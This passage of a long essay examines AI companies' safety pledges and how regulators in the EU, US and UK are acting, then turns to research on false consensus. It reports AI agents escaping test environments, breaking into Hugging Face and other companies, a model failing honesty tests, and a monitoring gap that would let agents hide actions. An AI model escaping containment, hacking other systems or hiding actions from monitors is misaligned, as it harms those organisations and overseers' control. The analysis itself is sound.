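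These points count against bad faith, but Anthropic is still harder for rivals to predict. Before February, a competitor could expect it to stop at some point whatever anyone else did, and could plan accordingly. Now the competitor has to guess what Anthropic believes about the whole industry. One of the index's experts argued that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The appeal to changed circumstances would also be more convincing if those circumstances had already occurred. If a company drops a promise because a rival has overtaken it with an unsafe model, others can check that this happened, but they can't check a forecast in the same way.

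Ten months earlier, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement as soon as it appeared. The full *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than the statement suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

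The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it looks. Once a rival has released a system that helps people make weapons, a second such system adds less danger than the first, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its safeguards changes little. OpenAI would still have to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but this means the least careful company determines the minimum.

The two policies differ most when a company doesn't know how careful its rivals are. The table covers the case where Anthropic has no clear lead.

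| What the company knows about rivals | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong precautions | Will delay until it matches them | Keeps its own requirements |
| One is careless | Makes no promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Not enough to tell | Makes no promise to delay | Keeps its own requirements |

OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards only if it has proof that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's policy requires it to wait only if it has proof that its rivals are careful. An unfounded suspicion should therefore not change OpenAI's safeguards, but it could release Anthropic from a delay. If two companies both had Anthropic's policy and would gladly wait for each other, neither would have to wait until it could prove that the other was careful. Their policies would put them in the assurance game described earlier. Anthropic responds that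 conditional promises reward companies for showing that they are careful, which is true if enough companies do so.

As written, OpenAI's clause is the safer of the two, but the framework may not bind OpenAI very tightly. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, while its leadership makes the final decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework as a whole doesn't guarantee any practice that would reduce risk. If they are right, OpenAI hardly needs the permission that the clause about rivals gives it.

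### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, connects the decision with OpenAI's finding that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

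In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and some escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

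OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases.

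These were real sacrifices. Competitors could keep training during the eleven days, which is about 3% of a year, and the loss of sales and attention from a cancelled launch was probably greater. OpenAI raised its standards here, although someone who had read only its clause about rivals might have expected it to look for a reason to lower them.

However, a company that cared little about the public might have done much of this too. OpenAI's agents were getting out of its systems, which threatened its secrets and exposed it to lawsuits. A model that fails honesty tests may also be a bad product. And OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

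The episode also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has followed its own policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two danger thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it decided that Astra might already have reached that level. This looks like a failure, although OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update and had not committed to it. But OpenAI had also promised extra safeguards while developing any model at that level, and pausing to strengthen its defences fits that promise well.

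Anthropic has also made a costly choice, one that didn't follow an accident. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep some of its limits. It is weaker evidence that the company would delay a dangerous model, because a delay could put it behind its competitors in a way that losing one customer doesn't.

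### What outsiders can't see

The index's experts ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which the company had deliberately left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, disclosed the same month that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the safety monitoring it uses on its public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes both cases.

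This doesn't show that the experts ranked the companies in reverse order. Only very capable models can break into other companies by themselves, and the public learns of a break-in only if somebody detects and reports it. A company with an F may have had no such accident because its models are weaker, or may have had one that it never detected. The experts had also noticed a relevant weakness in OpenAI's testing. The company had told the institute that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", which left that period largely unexamined.

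The accidents showed that a company's public tests can be a poor guide to how it treats its models in private. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies often run without important safeguards, and that published evaluations may not represent how the companies use them. Chan had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so he is hardly a hostile outsider.

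Inspections help, but they also leave gaps. In a pilot review, METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Admitting so many failures is embarrassing, but a rival that has admitted none may not have looked for them.

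Outsiders can also miss good conduct. When a company quietly holds back a model for three months for safety reasons, it looks to them as if the company was slow to finish the model.

### Which observations should change an estimate?

The reasoning about Altman's public agreement with Amodei applies to conduct too: what matters is how much more likely a committed company would be to do the thing than an uncommitted one. In terms of odds (a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1),

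odds afterwards = odds before × (chance if committed / chance if uncommitted).

The table applies this rule to someone who thinks a rival is 50% likely to be committed to safety. The percentages are invented, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Observation | Chance if committed | Chance if uncommitted | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a general pledge | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Pauses after a public accident | 90% | 60% | 60% |
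| Delays a finished model without an accident, while a rival prepares to launch | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Openly drops a promise to pause before it is tested | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Releases a model that crossed its own danger line, without the safeguards it promised | 5% | 40% | 11% |

Delaying a finished model raises the estimate of a company's commitment the most, even though a committed company would do it less than half the time. It might think its model is safe, or fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. Because even committed companies often don't delay, failing to delay lowers the estimate less than delaying would have raised it. If a rival had the opportunity to delay and launched anyway, the estimate of its commitment would fall from 50% to 39%. If it never had the opportunity, the estimate shouldn't change.

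Accidents should be judged separately because they may show incompetence more than indifference. The Hugging Face break-in should lower a rival's estimate of how well OpenAI could contain its models in July. Whether it should also lower the rival's estimate of OpenAI's commitment depends on why the safeguards were off and what the company did next. Observations that share a cause also shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed containment failures, so someone who has already given it credit for the first pause should give it less for the second.

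Anthropic's policy could one day provide a much better test. The company has promised that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. A long delay in that position would give its rivals strong evidence that it intends to keep its promises. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is clear enough, so if it never delays, rivals may not be able to tell whether it broke the promise or never thought the promise applied.

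## Are researchers right about how seriously regulators take AI safety?

American AI experts expected little of their government in 2024, and the federal record since then has mostly matched their expectations. Their accuracy is hard to judge more precisely because the pollsters asked about the US government in general without saying what would count as regulating well. The European Union has done more than a thorough pessimist would have predicted. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it has started questioning them, though it appears not to have fined any by early December.

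### What AI experts expected of Washington

The best evidence comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024 and reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It did not weight the answers because nobody knows the exact make-up of the profession, so the results describe only the people who replied.

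Of these experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, adds that 21% were unsure, so at most 23% worried more about too much regulation. Similar shares had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53%) and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly (55%).

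So at least 9% of the experts (56 + 53 − 100), and probably many more, both feared that the government would regulate too little and didn't trust it to regulate well. These views are compatible, because someone can think regulation is badly needed and still doubt the government's ability to do it.

Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. The two groups gave similar answers about government. Private-sector experts may know more about how companies behave, or may think well of their own side, but neither explanation applies to government. The similar answers are some evidence that pessimism about government doesn't just reflect where respondents work.

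The survey closed days before Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, and the experts may well think differently now. Among the public, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI while a Democrat was president, so opinions of "the government" probably depend partly on who is running it. No one seems to have asked AI experts the same questions since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics about the field, still relies on the 2024 survey for much of its comparison between experts and the public, and its newer figures on trust in regulators come only from the public.

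Those newer figures show how much the wording matters. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country it surveyed. At about the same time, Pew found that 44% trusted it to regulate AI effectively. The samples also differed, but whether a researcher who guessed 38% overestimated or underestimated public trust would depend on which poll was used.

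More fundamentally, Pew's questions for experts combine a prediction of what the government will do with a standard for what it should do. Two experts could predict the same law but disagree about whether it went too far or not far enough. A low-confidence answer also doesn't show what the respondent thinks is wrong. One university researcher told Pew's interviewers that members of Congress "don't understand it at all" and doubted that they could bring in enough experts, which is a complaint about capacity. An expert who thought politicians understood AI but didn't want to upset the industry would have given the same survey answer.

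### Two surveys of people closer to government

Most respondents to two more recent surveys, both from 2026, were not AI researchers. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses collected between April and June, mainly from members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organisation. Of the 232 who described their background, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 84% were based in North America. Two in five were 65 or older.

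In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, more than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to a patchwork of competing national systems than to a common set of enforced rules. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. These results appear under a heading about how governance is failing, but the 5% is a worldwide forecast. The Council's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how well regulators, courts and civic institutions "in different countries" would have kept up by 2035. Someone could think that the EU was doing well in 2026 and still expect most countries to be behind nine years later.

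We can infer a little about AI researchers from this result. Around 237 people answered the question, so 5% is about a dozen. Even if all of them were among the roughly 39 respondents who worked in AI research, more than two thirds of those researchers were less hopeful. Some of these may have chosen "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so they did not necessarily all expect institutions to fail.

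*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the other survey, of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The survey was done for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Two of its results on regulation come from optional cybersecurity questions, which 42 people answered. Of these, 93% favoured some regulatory standard for AI-related cyber risks, and 85% wanted oversight in place before systems reached advanced cyber capabilities.

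The 93% who wanted a standard disagreed about what it should be. A mixture of federal minimum rules and rules for each sector was favored by 36%, separate standards for each sector by 31%, and mandatory federal requirements across all sectors by 26%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reported this as 93% support for "mandatory regulations", which goes beyond the published result because only the last option was explicitly mandatory. It also makes the group sound more united than it was. About 39 people wanted some kind of standard, but no single option had more than about 15 supporters.

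Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that respondents broadly want guardrails but have little confidence that institutions can deliver them. In written comments, respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise, depended on companies for information and could not evaluate models independently. One expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat". These respondents can see the government's shortcomings better than most AI researchers can, although officials in every field tend to say that they lack staff and expertise.

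### Officials who worry in private

The practitioners' answers suggest that an AI researcher could judge the US government's actions correctly but still misjudge what people in it think. Among the practitioners, 87% saw at least a 10% chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years. Fifty-six of them estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and also gave a limit on the risk society should accept, and 61% of this group put the risk at or above their limit. The Institute for Security and Technology says that strong support for regulation in anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it.

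The officials' silence could reflect pluralistic ignorance, as with Katz's fraternity members. If officials keep quiet because they think their colleagues would disapprove, both outsiders and other officials will underestimate their concern. But the silence could also have more ordinary causes, since serving officials often can't campaign for laws in public and some respondents had left government. Nobody asked the practitioners what they thought their colleagues would answer, so it isn't known whether they misjudge one another.

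The survey's respondents may be more worried about AI than the typical official. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a think tank's chief executive as saying that 93% of them had engaged with AI policy. People who choose to work on AI policy, and then answer 70 questions about it, are more likely than most to think it matters. Even so, when respondents had to weigh speed of development against safety, only 32% leaned towards safety, while 38% wanted a balance and 29% leaned towards speed.

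### The European Union: large powers, small staff

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on AI safety, and it treats general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" uses of AI. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't penalise them for breaches until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

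The Commission has used its milder powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the Commission confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes requests for details about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A panel of scientists that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio advises the AI Office.

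The lack of a fine so far is only weak evidence that the regulator is timid. Even a determined regulator has to collect documents and hear the company's defence, and four months is a short time for that. The EU has also shown that it will eventually punish large American technology companies, with fines as high as $1.3 billion under its data protection law.

There is more reason to doubt the EU regulator's capacity than its commitment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 staff on LinkedIn. The comparison is unfair, since inspectors don't have to build anything, but 36 people would struggle to examine several developers' models in depth if each released a new one every few months.

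Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover models that are still being tested, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico thinks this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. If the companies win, the Commission could be unable to act on such an accident even if it has the will and the staff.

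A developer deciding how careful to be needs to estimate how likely a penalty is and how much it would cost. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is €30 million, or about one day's sales, which is unlikely to decide whether it delays a major release. Losing access to the EU market could cost more. If a fifth of the company's sales came from the EU, a two-month ban would mean about €330 million in lost sales. A researcher who asks only whether the EU will fine anyone may therefore overlook the stronger threat of losing market access.

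### What the delay in Europe was about

The EU also postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026, but this is poor evidence about how it will treat frontier AI because the delay didn't affect the duties of general-purpose model developers. The postponed duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and those used in products like medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

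The official explanation for the delay was a lack of capacity. Technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Governments have an obvious incentive to give this explanation, and there were also signs of weakening political will. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that in the first half of 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. The Trump administration was also lobbying against the Act. Lack of capacity and weakening will probably each explain part of the delay. But legislators set fixed dates, when they could easily have postponed the duties indefinitely by tying them to the completion of the standards.

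Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has banned companies from selling AI systems in the EU that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers general image tools that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards, as well as apps built for the purpose.

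The EU was thus delaying some duties and adding others in a single law, so whether it is "serious" about AI depends on which harm is meant. An AI researcher who worries mainly about losing control of advanced systems would learn little from the ban on sexual images, except that the EU can still agree on strict AI rules when the harm is visible and hardly anyone defends it.

### The United States: a weak centre and busier states

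Federal policy moved away from safety rules after the experts answered Pew's questions. According to Kraus, both chambers of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. The White House published an AI plan with a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gained the task of protecting American technology from burdensome foreign rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's dismissal of a pause in September 2026 was consistent with this shift.

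The 56% who feared too little regulation therefore look right by their own standards, though some may have been right by luck. An expert who expected Congress to be too slow and divided to pass anything had a reason that didn't depend on who won the election. Another may have expected the Biden administration's approach to continue and fall a little short, without foreseeing a government that saw many AI rules as a threat to innovation.

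The accidents of summer 2026 were an early test of another common belief, that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. More than 70% of the CFR's respondents had said it would, and only 9% expected it to make little difference. They answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the weeks after the break-in, advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation and a House subcommittee requested a briefing, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. A briefing is a modest response to an attack by an American company's software on another company. But nobody died, and respondents may have imagined something much worse when they read "serious".

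Capacity is also a problem in Washington. According to the foreword to the practitioners' survey, the government lacks dedicated, independent means of testing AI systems. If that is right, effective regulation wouldn't follow quickly even if the White House or Congress began to take AI safety more seriously. At the survey's launch, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute suggested looking for what the executive could do with its existing powers, because Congress is slow and "these days it's slower than usual".

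The states have been more active. Kraus counts 18 new AI laws in California and mentions others in Texas and Utah. The number of laws proves little by itself, since some, like Utah's, concern mental health chatbots. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish safety frameworks, which companies had previously promised to write voluntarily at the Seoul summit.

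Pew asked experts about "the U.S. government," not California, so those who said it wouldn't go far enough weren't wrong about California. A developer would be wrong, however, to conclude from federal inaction that there are no binding rules at all. State laws can still be fragile. Members of Congress have tried to override them, and Colorado's governor, who signed one of the most important state AI laws in 2024, supported a federal moratorium on such laws a year later.

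### Britain, and the weight of official words

Britain is in some ways the reverse of the EU. It announced £100 million for the team that became its AI Safety Institute, but by August 2025 it was still putting off AI legislation. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus treats this as part of a wider retreat from safety, but admits that some might see the new name as largely cosmetic.

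Britain's AI institute probably still took catastrophic risk seriously after its name changed. The subjects it dropped have little to do with models escaping human control, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a report it published in August 2026 on a security incident involving a frontier model. A researcher who inferred from the new name that the government had stopped studying dangerous models was therefore wrong. The prediction that Britain would be slow to legislate was correct up to August 2025, the date of Kraus's article.

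Official language deserves the same caution as company pledges, because governments can easily add or remove a word. Kraus points out that the word "safety" doesn't appear in the AI statement that the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, issued in 2025. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct that covered dangers such as self-replicating models. The change shows that safety was losing political support. But the earlier code was voluntary, so a researcher who took it as evidence of commitment in 2023 was probably too generous even then.

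An observer focused on Trump would miss other causes of the retreat. France had proposed bringing general-purpose models under the AI Act, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for them. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the firm. Governments that want a national champion have much the same reason to go easy on safety as a company that wants to beat its competitors.

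### Where the pessimists are right

No survey has asked AI researchers what they expect of each of these governments separately. The closest evidence for the EU is the fairly high trust rating that machine learning researchers gave it in 2019, before it had an AI law to enforce. The table therefore compares each government's record with a simple pessimistic belief, that regulators won't do anything that binds frontier developers.

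| Jurisdiction | Will | Capacity | "They won't do anything binding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Weak since 2025 | Weak, according to practitioners | Mostly right so far |
| US states | Strong in some, under federal pressure | Hard to judge | Wrong about California |
| EU | Mixed, but enough to open inquiries | Wide legal powers, 36 evaluators | Wrong about rules, untested on penalties |
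| UK | Weak on legislation up to August 2025 | Technical expertise, but no dedicated AI law by then | Right up to August 2025 |

Pessimism also looks justified about international rules. The CFR's respondents expected little there, though their forecast runs to 2035 and nobody can check it yet. Pessimism is least accurate when people assume that other governments treat AI safety as Washington does. American developers who sell in Europe have to follow European rules there, whatever their own government thinks of those rules.

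The table can't include the belief that regulators "don't take AI safety seriously" because it could refer to officials' private concern, which seems considerable among the practitioners, or to laws, budgets or penalties. Pessimists and optimists can always cite whichever of these best supports their view.

### What a call for regulation reveals

AI companies and their staff have repeatedly asked governments to act, as in the July 2026 letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. But people can ask for regulation without trusting regulators to do the job. Many of the Pew experts, for example, wanted more regulation from a government in which they had little confidence.

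A company can sincerely want regulators to act, and have good reason to ask them to, even if it thinks they are 90% likely to fail. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, each company gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush, so an enforced rule that moved them from rushing to care would be worth 2 to each. If campaigning for the rule lowers a company's payoff by 0.1, campaigning is worthwhile when it raises the chance of getting the rule by more than 5 percentage points.

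An insincere company can make the same request for the opposite reason. If it is sure that no rule will come, it can look responsible by calling for one and never have to obey it. A company that expects a rule may also hope to shape it, which shows confidence in its own influence rather than in the regulator. The CFR's respondents named regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators, among their top concerns. One of the national security practitioners feared that officials who lack expertise will rely too heavily on what companies tell them.

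A company's response to a specific rule is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and correcting problems. Signing goes further than asking somebody else to act, though the AI Act would impose duties on them even if they hadn't signed. Lobbying can suggest less commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that some leaders' reassuring words didn't match their companies' positions on legislation. The current inquiry should add to the evidence, because a company that wants a capable regulator has a reason to hand over full records of how its agents escaped, even where its lawyers think the AI Act doesn't oblige it to.

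## Why do people misjudge how many others share their view?

AI researchers have to guess what colleagues, rivals and officials think about safety after hearing from only a few of them. Psychologists have found that people make fairly regular mistakes in such guesses, even when they have nothing to gain from being wrong. They rely on their own opinions to guess other people's, which can produce false consensus. A whole group can also misjudge its own members' views (pluralistic ignorance) because members keep quiet or hear mostly from the loudest among them. Nearly all the evidence comes from students, the general public and other sciences, so it can suggest but not prove what AI researchers get wrong.

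### Who would wear the sign?

In the 1970s, an experimenter asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students thought they were in a study of communication techniques, and they could refuse and still get their course credit. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, report that 48 agreed and 32 refused. When the students estimated how many of their peers would agree, those who had agreed guessed 62% on average, and those who had refused guessed 33%.

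The true share was 60%, so the students who agreed were almost exactly right, and those who refused accounted for most of the error. The average guess of all 80 students was about 50%, ten points too low. As in the invented company of 100 researchers, the group as a whole misjudged itself, and the guesses of its two camps also differed.

The gap was about as large when 104 other students only imagined the request (61% against 30%). A separate questionnaire covered 34 traits, habits and expectations. On 32 of the 34 items, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did. The effect was weakest for everyday activities such as playing tennis, possibly because students can see how often their friends do these things, but not how often their friends have private thoughts, such as about dying.

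Ross and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap that don't involve vanity. People mostly spend time with others who resemble them, and they find their own choice easier to imagine than the alternative. They also fill in missing details about a situation, which affects both their own decision and their guess about what others would do. For example, a student who pictured crowds jeering at the sign would refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse too.

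The last reason matters here because "safety" is a vague word. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger gaps on questions that left more room for interpretation. One engineer might take "safety" to mean stopping a chatbot from giving out weapon recipes, and another might take it to mean keeping control of a model that can copy itself. They could give very different estimates of how many colleagues "take safety seriously", even if they had the same information.

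### One's own opinion is also evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that a gap between the two camps' estimates doesn't show that anybody has reasoned badly. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates the argument with a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. If one person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one, the first should expect more blue chips in the bag than the second does. If they learned nothing from one chip, they would learn nothing from a second, and by the same logic they could draw 100,000 chips without learning anything.

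A person's own opinion can be treated as a sample of one from their group, although it isn't drawn at random. Dawes asks why a student's own choice should be any less informative about Stanford students than the previous student's choice.

The size of the reasonable gap depends on what people believe at the start. The simplest assumption is a uniform prior, which treats every possible level of support from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under that assumption, a bag with 80% blue chips starts out exactly as likely as one with 20%. After someone draws a blue chip it is four times as likely, because it yields blue chips four times as often. Averaging over all the possible bags with their new weights gives a simple rule. If k out of n known people hold a view, the best estimate of its support is

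(k + 1) / (n + 2).

For someone who knows only their own opinion, n = 1. If they hold the view, k = 1 and the estimate is 2/3; if they reject it, k = 0 and the estimate is 1/3. Two reasonable people can therefore differ by 33 percentage points.

The gap shrinks quickly as people learn more of their colleagues' views. Suppose both also know the views of the same ten colleagues, five of whom are in favour. Counting their own view, the supporter knows of six supporters among eleven people and estimates 7/13, or 54%, while the opponent knows of five and estimates 6/13, or 46%. The gap is 1/13, about 8 points, and would be the same however many of the ten were in favour. In general, a supporter and an opponent who know the views of the same m colleagues should differ by 1/(m + 3).

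By this standard, the 29-point gap among the Stanford students is no larger than someone who knew nothing about their peers could justify. But the gap was about 18 points for "Eat at Joe's" and 40 for "Repent", and 40 is more than the standard allows even for someone who knows nothing. The students must also have known something about their peers, which should have narrowed the gap. But a student who began by assuming that almost everyone would react the same way could justify a wider one. Ross and colleagues didn't measure what students knew or assumed beforehand, so their experiment can't show how much of the gap was a mistake.

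In the invented company, supporters and opponents of putting safety first differed by 20 points in their estimates of how many colleagues supported it. That gap would be reasonable if they knew the views of only two colleagues, but suspicious if they had worked together for years.

Relying on one's own opinion can make estimates of others' opinions more accurate. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon predicted how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality test. The Oregon students were quite accurate when they predicted the same answer they had given, and had no accuracy when they predicted the opposite. A researcher who ignores her own view to be objective would lose information about what her peers think.

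### Testing for a bias beyond Dawes's rule

Dawes accepts that people make a real mistake if they give their own opinion more weight than somebody else's. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested for this in three experiments with American students.

In the first, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many American adults would agree. Krueger and Clement compared these estimates with the true figures from a national sample. Students tended to overestimate agreement more on the statements they agreed with themselves, though the correlation was small (0.16). The bias was no smaller among students who were explicitly warned about it, shown the correct figure after every guess, or both.

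The same experiment also supports Dawes. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the true figures, and the correlation disappeared when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. So the students gave their own opinions too much weight, but they would have guessed less accurately if they had ignored them.

The second experiment tested whether students gave their own opinion more weight than someone else's. Students said whether criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, then learned how one other student had supposedly answered. When the two answers differed, students who had agreed with the statement estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who had disagreed estimated 47%. These estimates should have been about the same, because the two opposing answers roughly cancel out. Students' own answers had more than twice as much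 influence as the stranger's. Students also expected the stranger's own answer to skew the stranger's estimate, but they hardly changed their own estimates.

In the third, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting some of its participants by chance. When told that all 20 participants they had met had worn the sign, students who would have worn it estimated that 67% of all participants had done so, while those who would have refused estimated 52%. By Dawes's rule, both groups should have estimated more than 90%, and their estimates should have differed by only about 4 points.

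Egocentrism may not explain this last result. The larger mistake was to learn so little from 20 other people. Students who estimated the contents of an urn were also too cautious, though less so. After 20 blue chips in a row, they guessed that 84% of the chips were blue.

The students may also have had doubts about the people described to them. The stranger in the second experiment didn't exist, and neither experiment paid students for accurate guesses. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, paid people for accurate estimates and showed them what other participants had really chosen. The bias disappeared, and on average people gave their own choice too little weight.

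### When other people's views have to be worked out

In *The False Consensus Effect*, the same two economists made the bias reappear (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004). They put 128 students into groups of four and let each student decide whether to run a lottery. Every lottery cost each member of the group €2 and paid €10 to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and could win €15 for a correct answer.

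Some students learned how many lotteries their group had run. Others learned only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number. For example, a student who had chosen a lottery and ended up with €16 could infer that exactly one other member had also chosen one, because no other number of lotteries would produce that payoff. All members of a group therefore had access to the same facts, so those who had chosen a lottery had no reason to make higher estimates than those who hadn't.

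Students underweighted their own choice in all but one of the groups when they were given the number, but overweighted it in every group when they had to work the number out. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people fail to use information that takes a little effort to extract, not that they regard their own view as special.

This explanation is more convincing, at least when people have a reason to judge accurately. It also fits AI companies better, because engineers there have to infer their colleagues' opinions from who raises concerns, who volunteers for testing and who complains when a launch is delayed. If Engelmann and Strobel are right, engineers will rely on their own opinions more than they should, even when they have plenty of evidence about everyone else's.

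### Silence and loud minorities

False consensus can explain why supporters and opponents of a view make different guesses about how common it is, but not why both groups might be wrong in the same direction. Researchers usually try to explain such shared errors by looking at what people hear from one another.

Miller describes a lecture that has confused most of the class. When the lecturer invites questions, each confused student stays silent for fear of sounding stupid, but assumes the others are silent because they understand. The same could happen in a meeting about a model's release, where eight of ten people have doubts but each takes the others' silence for confidence.

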